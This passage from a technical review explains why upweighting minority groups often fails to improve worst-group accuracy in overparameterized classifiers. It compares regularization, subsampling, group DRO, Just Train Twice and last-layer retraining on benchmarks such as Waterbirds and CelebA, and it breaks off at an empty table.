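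The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 settings gave a test image the same label. Networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because it is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.

A penalty on large parameters restored part of the class weights' effect, as in the two-point example. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not, probably because it doesn't stop the parameters from growing. In a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer, the class weights still mattered after 1,000 passes, but the effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. They don't know why, since the last layer of the normalized network still had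 large parameters.

They also flipped 5% of the labels, so that no rule could classify new images perfectly. The network could still fit its training set, and the weights still had little effect. This suggests that weights have little effect when the model can separate the training examples, even if the classes overlap in reality.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When BERT was trained to recognize paraphrases, its test predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so many training runs stop early enough for the weights to matter, whether or not anyone intended the early stopping as regularization.

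Byrd and Lipton object that regularization makes weights hard to interpret. In the table above, a weight of 10 moves the boundary by 0.52 or by 0.08, depending on λ. A practitioner can't determine which λ to use from the ratio of test to training probabilities.

### What the theorems cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of these results. For a linear classifier on separable data, they bound the distance between the direction of the parameters after t steps and the maximum-margin direction θ*:

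$$\left\|\frac{\theta^{(t)}}{\|\theta^{(t)}\|}-\theta^*\right\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the largest possible margin, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. The vector p* gives how much each example contributes to determining the maximum-margin boundary, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights w, scaled to sum to 1, are from p*. In the two-point example, both points contribute equally, so this divergence is 0 for equal weights and 0.55 for weights of 10 and 1.

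The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast the classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary but not the boundary it converges to. The log t in the denominator is consistent with the slow drift in the example, since halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. If a linear boundary can't separate the data, the weights permanently affect the classifier, because some errors remain.

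For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove that the margin approaches its maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero, however the examples are weighted. This result is weaker, since two networks could have the same margin but different boundaries. It also requires a loss that falls exponentially and layers without constant terms.

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so it needs a more general argument. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, consider any method that trains on a weighted average of losses, including methods whose weights change. Their argument is simplest for linear regression with more features than examples:

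1. The gradient of the squared error on example i is a multiple of its input vector $x_i$.
2. Every update is therefore a combination of $x_1,\dots,x_n$, whatever the weights, so the total change from the starting parameters is also such a combination.
3. If the input vectors are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all n examples.
4. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must end at that solution.

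In an experiment on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. Adding a small regularization penalty made no difference, but with a penalty 100 times as large, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods gave different solutions.

They prove that, for wide networks, a penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data if it is to noticeably change the predictions. With squared error, if a reweighted network with a penalty still gets its training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary, unpenalized training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. They prove a similar result for logistic loss, where the reweighted network agrees with a maximum-margin classifier except on inputs close to the decision boundary.

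The proofs assume that the model is linear or an extremely wide, fully connected network, and that training continues indefinitely. The results for unpenalized training also assume that every example's weight settles at a positive value. Networks this wide behave almost like linear models on features fixed at the start of training, so the theorems don't describe a network that learns new features. A ResNet-50 trained for 300 passes meets neither of the two main assumptions, which could be why group DRO still beat standard training on Waterbirds with default settings. ResNet-50's batch normalization could also have helped. But neither possibility explains why group DRO showed no gain with a ResNet-50 on CelebA.

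The features in these proofs are fixed, and upweighting can fail even when the core feature is one of the linear model's inputs. So if upweighting fails in a deep network, that alone is not evidence that the network hasn't learned the core feature.

### Why the shared solution favors the proxy

Vanishing weights explain why upweighting and standard training reach the same solution, but not why that solution relies on the proxy. In their 2020 paper on overparameterization, the use of models larger than needed to fit the training data, Sagawa and colleagues suggest that relying on the proxy requires less memorization.

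The analysis uses a linear model with three kinds of input. The core feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise. The proxy feature equals the proxy's value (+1 or −1) plus much less noise. The remaining inputs are N features of pure noise. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can memorize a training example by using that example's noise to correct its score, with almost no effect on any other example.

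The maximum-margin classifier has the same direction as the smallest parameter vector that gives every training example a signed score of at least 1. Memorizing an example adds to the length of that vector. A classifier that uses the proxy has to memorize only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples, while a classifier that uses the noisier core feature has to memorize some fraction of all n examples. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

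$$\|w_{\text{proxy}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where the γs are constants, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the approximate squared length of each noise vector, the first bound holds for some classifier that ignores the core feature, and the second holds for every classifier that ignores the proxy. If the minority is small enough, using the proxy gives the shorter vector.

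To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 3,000 examples, 300 of them in minority groups, and the noise in the core feature has a standard deviation of 1. The core feature then has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples. A classifier that has to memorize only the examples its main feature gets wrong would memorize about 476 if it used the core feature and 300 if it used the proxy.

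Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features, and that upweighting can keep it below one quarter when there are none. But the first result requires that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. Their simulations, which use a related setup, show a similar pattern when the minority is 10% of the data. The best upweighted model in these simulations was small and had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models leveled off at around 55%. When they replaced the proxy with noise, large models did best.

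The explanation depends on the core feature being noisier than the proxy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also rely on the proxy because the core feature is more complex. That seems at least as likely when the core feature is the bird and the proxy is the background.

They also trained models of different sizes on real images, using inverse-frequency weights. For CelebA, they changed the width of a small residual network. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed ResNet-18 not trained on Waterbirds, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and fitted a linear classifier to those features. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

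| Dataset | Best small model, upweighted | Large models, upweighted | Standard training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | at most 57.6% | about 56% |

The large models fitted every training example, and the small ones did not. Average accuracy improved with size, so a researcher looking only at the average would have chosen a large model. Using a small model without upweighting did not help either.

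The best Waterbirds classifier used 90 random features. The larger classifiers had many more features computed from the same ResNet-18 output, so they probably had enough information about the bird but used it in a way that worked less well on new minority images.

### Discarding majority examples

If upweighting has no effect, subsampling, which discards most of the majority examples, can still work. In the invented example, keeping only 300 of the 2,700 majority examples leaves 600 in total. A classifier that uses the core feature now has to memorize about 95 examples, while one that uses the proxy still has to memorize 300.

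Upweighting doesn't change these numbers. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) points out that giving an example a weight of 10 is the same as including it ten times. A model that has memorized the example has also memorized its copies, and because the copies are all at the same point, they don't change the maximum-margin boundary.

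Sagawa and colleagues subsampled every group to the size of the smallest, which left 224 images in Waterbirds and 3.4% of the training set in CelebA. Larger models then did better on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, more than 10 points above the best small network trained with upweighting, with about the same average accuracy. On Waterbirds, subsampling worked reasonably well for most penalties between $10^{-9}$ and 100, while upweighting with a large model required a carefully chosen strong penalty.

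Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a different explanation, based on extreme examples. A maximum-margin boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, and the most extreme examples in a large group are likely to be further from its center than those in a small group. The largest of 56 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.2, and the largest of 3,498 about 3.5. Suppose two classes of these sizes have the same normal distribution around different centers. The larger class reaches about 1.3 standard deviations further toward the other, which shifts the boundary by about half that amount toward the smaller class. Discarding data from the larger class until the sizes are equal removes the shift. If the distributions are uniform, both classes already reach almost to their edges, so discarding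 data doesn't help.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' result for proxy features requires the majority group to be so spread out that it surrounds the minority group of the same class. The minority examples then have no influence on the boundary. This result may not apply to a proxy that separates the groups clearly. They found that the features of a trained Waterbirds network have tails and don't look uniform, but this only shows that their mechanism could contribute.

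Idrissi and colleagues balanced either classes or groups, by weighted sampling or by discarding examples, and compared the results on all four benchmarks. They also measured how much worst-group accuracy fell when they considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Method | With tuned regularization | With weak regularization |
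|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Classes balanced by weighting | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Groups balanced by weighting | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

With tuned regularization, weighting the groups and discarding examples from them work about equally well. With weak regularization, weighting loses 12 points and discarding loses only 1.5, as the theory predicts. Two other results fit the theory less well. Standard training also loses 9.4 points with weak regularization, so much of the benefit of regularization isn't specific to upweighting. Group DRO still leads standard training by about 6 points with weak regularization, probably in part because the models for the two text datasets were trained for only seven passes, which may be too few for the weights to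 lose their effect.

Balancing classes by discarding examples did worse than standard training. In Waterbirds, this method would keep 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds, including on average only 56 of the 184 on water. The background would still match the bird about 95% of the time, so the proxy would be about as predictive as before, and the network would have less data to learn from.

On MultiNLI, discarding group examples reached 68.9%, about the same as weighting and well below group DRO. But on Waterbirds it reached 89.1%, the best result in the comparison. Idrissi and colleagues note that this could mean the benchmarks are too easy, or that weighting makes poor use of the extra data.

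They also observe that weighted sampling with early stopping resembles subsampling. Their best weighted model on Waterbirds stopped training after three passes. If each pass draws 4,795 images, split equally among the groups, training uses each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times and never uses roughly a third of the images of landbirds on land.

### Losses that keep the weights effective

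Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the model. They propose a loss that, for signed scores m above a threshold, falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$. For linear classifiers on separable data, they prove that gradient descent then approaches the direction that minimizes

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

among parameter vectors of length 1, and this direction depends on the weights. In the two-point example with α = 1, the ratio of the signed scores approaches the cube root of 10, about 2.15. The boundary settles at −0.37 and stays there however long training continues.

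Because of the cube root, large imbalances call for very large weights. In a theoretical setting where one class has τ times as many examples as the other, Wang and colleagues prove good test accuracy for weights of about τ³, rather than the usual τ. Kimura and Hino describe an older remedy that does the opposite, raising importance weights to a power between 0 and 1 to make training more stable.

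Wang and colleagues trained networks without regularization on an unbalanced set of cats and dogs and on 2% of CelebA, and kept training them after they reached perfect training accuracy. With weights, their loss gave up to 9 points better test accuracy than cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Early stopping improved test accuracy with both losses, so regularization was still useful. Discarding examples and using ordinary cross-entropy was also a strong baseline.

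Another option is to change the scores inside the logistic loss. Zhai and colleagues discuss methods that add a constant to the scores of small groups or multiply those scores by a constant. Only multiplication changes where training ends up. Subtracting ln 10 from the signed score of the point at +1 has the same long-run effect as giving the point a weight of 10, so it fades. If the point's signed score is halved in the loss, training approaches a solution where its original score is twice the other point's, which permanently shifts the boundary to −1/3.

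A third approach limits memorization directly. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a training method from privacy research that caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so that no single example can influence the network much. On blond men in CelebA, ordinary training produced a large gap between training and test accuracy, and sampling the group more often made little difference. With capped and noisy gradients, the gap was small and the extra sampling improved test accuracy.

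### When to regularize first

Strong regularization is a reasonable starting point for upweighting minority groups if the network can fit every training example, the loss is logistic or cross-entropy, and training is long. Regularization matters less if any of these conditions fails. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a penalty had little effect on models too small to fit the data.

The regularization has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Its form also matters, as the results for dropout and for penalties on MultiNLI show. Without upweighting, a strong penalty can even lower worst-group accuracy, as it did for standard training on Waterbirds.

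Upweighting may not help even with suitable regularization. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies of more realistic tasks in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on standard training, even with early stopping. If group labels are available and the smallest group isn't too small, subsampling is a simpler first attempt. In a comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it also took only about 5 minutes per pass, compared with 33 for weighted groups.

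Both methods still need group labels for validation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst group fell by 17.2 points for weighting and 10.4 for discarding. Standard training lost 15.6 points, even though it doesn't use group labels to fit the model.

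## Upweighting misclassified examples

Group DRO, fixed group weights and subsampling all require a background label for every training image. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a network's mistakes instead. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first network relies mostly on the background, its mistakes should include many of the waterbirds on land.

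### Two rounds of training

1. Train a network in the standard way for T passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of every example in E and one copy of every other example. (Here λ is a number of copies, not the strength of a penalty.)
4. Train a second network on this set in the standard way, from the same pretrained starting point as the first.

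The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

Setting λ = 1 gives standard training. Liu and colleagues chose T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for the two text datasets.

The first network has to be weak enough to misclassify some training images, because otherwise there is nothing to upweight. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large weights helps ensure this, since a standard network trained under such a penalty misclassifies most waterbirds on land even in the training set. Too little training is also a problem, because the errors then reflect how little the network has learned overall. When Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 passes, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and fell on either side.

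In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) give evidence that the informative errors are those made early in training. They colored handwritten digits so that each digit almost always appeared in its own color, then tracked the loss during training. The loss on digits with the usual color quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the other digits.

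This happened only when the proxy was easier to learn than the core feature. A network trained to recognize the digits reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where color was uninformative, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When Nam and colleagues instead made color the label and the digit the proxy, accuracy was 99.97%, and the losses on the two kinds of example were almost indistinguishable.

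### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The last column is the share of the gap between standard training and group DRO that Just Train Twice closes.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
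| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

Liu and colleagues' headline figure, 75% of the gap closed, is the average of the last column. Average accuracy is about 4 points lower than with standard training. The largest drop is on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

The Waterbirds result holds up fairly well in reruns. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) reports 86.5% with the original settings, and *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports 84.6%. The baselines are a bigger concern, because Idrissi and colleagues' carefully tuned standard training came within 1.5 points of Just Train Twice on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The numbers come from different papers with different tuning budgets, but they suggest that one round of training can achieve a good part of the gain on the image datasets.

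### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the group labels, which the method doesn't use, to check how much of the worst group the error set contains. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Dataset | Share of worst group in error set | Worst group's share of error set | Worst group's share of training data | Size of error set, as share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
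| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 11% |

The error set includes most of the worst group, along with a larger number of examples from other groups. On MultiNLI, it contains nearly a third of the training data, and neutral pairs with a negation are only about twice as common in it as in the training data overall, which fits the smaller gain there.

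Liu and colleagues report enough figures for Waterbirds to estimate how many images from each group are in the error set and how much of the second network's training data comes from each group.

| Group | Images in error set | Share of group | Share of error set | Share of second training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 49 | 87.5% | 19% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 69 | 37% | 27% | 23% |
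| Waterbird on water | 136 | 13% | 53% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 13% |

More than half of the images in the error set are waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassifies them because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images.

When Liu and colleagues removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points, to 80.7%. One reason may be the change in how often the background matches the bird, shown in the last column. With the full error set, it matches in about 61% of the second network's training images, down from 95%. Without the extra copies of waterbirds on water, and with λ still at 100, it would match in only about 29%. The background would again be a proxy for the bird, but in reverse, because landbirds would outnumber waterbirds on water backgrounds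 by more than six to one.

The particular images in the error set matter much less than how many come from each group. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. Upweighting misclassified examples therefore helps mainly because it gets the group proportions roughly right.

Knowing the true minority groups doesn't help if the group proportions after upweighting are wrong. Liu and colleagues upweighted exactly the examples whose proxy and label disagree, and got worst-group accuracies of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, using 19 copies of each minority image would make bird type independent of background, but waterbirds would still be 23% of the data.

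On the other datasets, the first network's mistakes often reflect a rare label more than a failing proxy. Blond women make up about three quarters of the CelebA error set, although blond hair correlates with being female in this dataset. On CivilComments, toxic comments about every identity are around 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and non-toxic ones are less than a tenth as common. The first network was apparently predicting "not toxic" for almost every comment. Upweighting its errors therefore comes close to balancing the two labels, and Liu and colleagues note that label balancing alone matches group DRO on this dataset.

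*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* derives how many minority examples an error set should contain. Let ρ be the share of training examples where the proxy agrees with the label, and let ε be the probability that the first network's answer departs from the proxy. The network then misclassifies a fraction ε of the majority and 1 − ε of the minority, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

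With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. The share falls to one half when ε reaches 1 − ρ, so when exceptions are rare, even a low rate of unrelated errors can outnumber them. The actual share in Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds error set is about 46%. The formula assumes that the first network almost always follows the background, which would put 98% of the minority images in the error set. The actual network misclassified only about half of them, including just over a third of the landbirds on water.

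### Updating the weights during training

Just Train Twice fixes its error set before the second round. Two related methods keep revising which examples are hard.

Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased toward easy examples by the loss

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^{q}$ times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, an example that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 has its gradient multiplied by 0.95, and one with probability 0.1 by only 0.32. The network thus keeps reinforcing whatever it learned first.

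The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

$$W=\frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}}+\ell_{\text{second}}}.$$

Suppose the biased network assigns a probability of 0.05 to the correct label for a waterbird on land, and the second network assigns 0.5. The weight is then 0.81. For a landbird on land, if the two networks assign the correct label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, respectively, the weight is 0.09.

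On the colored digits, where color matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, this raised accuracy on test images with uninformative colors from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the color labels, reached 59.7%. The method did less well in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds, 77.2% on CelebA, 70.2% on MultiNLI and 58.8% on CivilComments.

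CVaR DRO, named after a measure of financial risk called conditional value at risk, uses a single network. It minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. Formally, it minimizes

$$\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i=1,\;\;0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

Because each weight is capped, the maximum puts equal weight on the αn examples with the highest loss. This protects every possible group of at least that size, so no one has to specify the groups. But most sets of high-loss examples don't correspond to any group of interest, and the gains in Liu and colleagues' experiments were small except on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments.

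Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR DRO emphasized. On Waterbirds, the share of its high-loss set made up of waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10%, and at times the set contained only a fifth of that group. On CelebA, the best α was so small that the high-loss set contained only 13% of blond men.

To test whether the constant revision was to blame, they changed Just Train Twice to recompute the error set from the second network's mistakes every K passes.

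| Passes between updates (K) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Updating the error set frequently hurt performance, but updating it every 50 passes did slightly better than never updating it (86.7%). These results support a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that holding the error set fixed is critical. Frequent updates probably hurt because minority images drop out of the error set as soon as the network fits them, and the network can then return to relying on the background.

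### Tuning still needs group labels

Just Train Twice trains both networks without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose T, λ, the learning rate and the penalty by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Choosing them by average validation accuracy gives very different results.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
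|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All six figures from tuning for average accuracy are below what standard training achieves when tuned for the worst group. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select longer training and weaker penalties, and upweighting loses its effect under those conditions.

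So someone still has to know what the proxy is and label some examples for it, though not many. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 images), but dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 portraits) was enough.

The practice is common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods, including some designed to work without group labels, and selects the final model for each by worst-group accuracy.

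*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* tries to remove this dependence. Its method repeatedly splits each class into examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong, and trains a separate output for each part. It uses the lowest validation accuracy among the parts it has found to decide when to stop splitting, so it uses no group labels. The branches for hard examples end up with 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men.

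### Mislabelled examples

This method cannot distinguish a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" from a minority example. The first network predicts "landbird", which does not match the label, so the image enters the error set. Oh et al. flipped a random share of the training labels and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Just Train Twice |
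|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 48.7% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 47.7% | 74.8% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 48.0% | 24.5% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 48.5% | 15.1% |

Label noise hardly affects standard training, but it makes Just Train Twice fail. At 20% noise, Just Train Twice's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 13.5%, so the network usually gives the wrong answer. If all 959 flipped images enter the error set and λ is 100, they supply 95,900 training examples per pass, compared with perhaps 25,000 with correct labels. Most of the second network's labels are therefore wrong, and it learns to reproduce them.

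Oh and colleagues followed the original experimental setup. Retuning λ on clean validation data should have prevented the worst of the collapse, since λ = 1 gives standard training, but would also have given up the method's benefit. Learning from Failure changed little on Waterbirds under the same noise but fell from 78.8% to 8.0% on CelebA with 10% of labels flipped.

Real datasets contain such errors too. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, looked for training examples whose representations lie unusually far from their class average. In MultiNLI, 10 of 100 such outliers had wrong labels, compared with 4 of 100 other examples. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the figures were 24 and 1. Removing outliers from the error set before upweighting raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3% but made no real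 difference on FEVER.

To fix this, Oh and colleagues select examples by the first network's uncertainty instead of its errors. Uncertainty depends only on the predicted probabilities, so flipping an image's label doesn't change it unless the network has memorized that label. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that the most uncertain examples are no more likely than the rest to be mislabelled, while high-loss examples are more likely to be. Their method, which trains the first network with a loss that discourages memorization, reached 81.8% on Waterbirds with 30% of labels flipped. Without noise it reached 82.8%, a little below Just Train Twice.

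More recent methods avoid the first network's errors in other ways. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how changing each example's weight would affect the loss on a small target set with group labels. When up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were flipped and the target set's labels were clean, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and the method gave mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero.

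Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare training images with a reference set of minority-group validation images, using features from a network never trained on the task. Within each class, they find the way to move the training images' total weight onto the reference images with the smallest total penalty, where moving weight between dissimilar images adds a larger penalty. Each image gets a score $f_i$ for how much that total would rise if the image had slightly more weight, and its training weight is proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where τ controls how uneven the weights are. Typical landbirds on land score high because they are numerous and look unlike the reference images. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird also scores high, because it looks unlike the waterbirds on land in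 the reference set.

On Waterbirds, this method reached 90.9% without noise and 85.3% with 30% of labels flipped. At that noise level, group DRO fell to 52.2%, and a method that applies error-based weights only to the last layer scored within a point of that. A version that used no group labels, even for tuning, reached 89.3% on clean data. But its reference set was the whole Waterbirds validation set, which its builders had already balanced so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

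*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) drops the requirement that the first network be weak. It selects examples by how sensitive a fully trained network is to perturbations of the input, and retraining with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. This result comes from a single run on one dataset. The method flagged about twice as many images as there are minority examples, but extra copies of correctly labelled majority images do little harm.

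### When the proxy never fails

If the background matches the bird in every training image, ρ = 1 in the formula above and the error set cannot contain any minority examples. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training data. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for standard training, 26.5% for Just Train Twice and 47.1% for group DRO, all below the 50% expected from guessing. These figures depend heavily on the training setup, since Kirichenko and colleagues' standard network reached 38.4% with a perfect proxy. Just Train Twice can still upweight hard majority images, which may explain why its worst-group accuracy was higher than standard training's, but its average accuracy was lower, at 44.6% compared with 60.5%.

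Lee and colleagues got 82.4% by using additional unlabelled images in which birds and backgrounds were mixed. They trained one network with two outputs that had to agree with the training labels but make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled images. Labels for 16 of those images were then enough to choose the better output.

When the proxy sometimes fails, a weak network's mistakes help locate the exceptions, along with rare labels and labelling errors. But these mistakes don't show whether the network has learned the core feature. In the earlier example with one number for the bird and one for the background, a network that encodes the bird perfectly but gives the background more weight misclassifies every waterbird on land, and a network with no number for the bird makes exactly the same mistakes. The success of the network trained in the second round doesn't show whether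 the first network had learned the core feature either, because the second round trains every layer and could have created that feature.

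## Deep feature reweighting and the evidence that core features are learned

Last-layer retraining leaves every layer but the last unchanged, so it can test what a network had already learned in standard training. Kirichenko and colleagues ran this test on several datasets and concluded that networks often learn the core feature well in standard training, even when their answers follow the proxy.

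The full argument that networks learn core features but underuse them has four premises:

1. A linear classifier can recover the core feature from the frozen representation.
2. Training on the correlated data put the core feature there, or at least kept it there.
3. The original last layer gives the core feature too little weight.
4. Changing only the last layer achieves what robust training of the whole network achieves.

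High worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining directly supports only the claim that the core feature is decodable. The feature could come from earlier training on other images. The new last layer could also help in some way other than giving the core feature more weight, such as moving the threshold between the classes.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

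1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the representation z of every example in a held-out set that has group labels.
3. Rescale each entry of z to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the held-out data.
4. Keep all held-out examples of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from every other group.
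5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this balanced subset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times and average the ten sets of weights to get the new last layer.

For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, step 5 minimizes

$$\lVert w\rVert_1+C\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right),$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. To choose C, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the classifier on half of the validation set and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit it on the whole validation set. C is the only setting they tune.

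In Waterbirds, the validation set contains 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water and 133 waterbirds on each background. A balanced subset therefore has 532 images, far fewer than the 2,048 entries of z, so many different linear classifiers can fit the subset perfectly. The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the resulting classifier uses few entries. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

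Averaging fits from several balanced subsets uses examples that a single subset would leave out. In Waterbirds, each subset includes about 28% of the landbirds, and more than 96% of the landbirds appear in at least one of the ten subsets. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 8,535 non-blond women, so one subset includes only 2% of those women. A single fit on CelebA reaches about 85% worst-group accuracy, while the average of three reaches 88.6%.

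In a balanced subset, the background agrees with the label in only half of the images, so it no longer helps predict the label. In the earlier example with one number for the bird and one for the background, the best weight for the background is then zero. Hill and colleagues consider the group balance of the held-out data the main reason last-layer retraining works.

Computing the representations takes one pass through the data, and fitting the new layer is then ordinary logistic regression. Even with 1.2 million images, this fitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

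### Birds without backgrounds

Before refitting any layers, Kirichenko and colleagues ran a cruder test in which they showed the original network each bird on a plain grey background. They trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, and on images of birds on grey. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. For birds on grey, the "worst group" is the bird type that the network recognizes less well.

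| Training images | Background agrees with label | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
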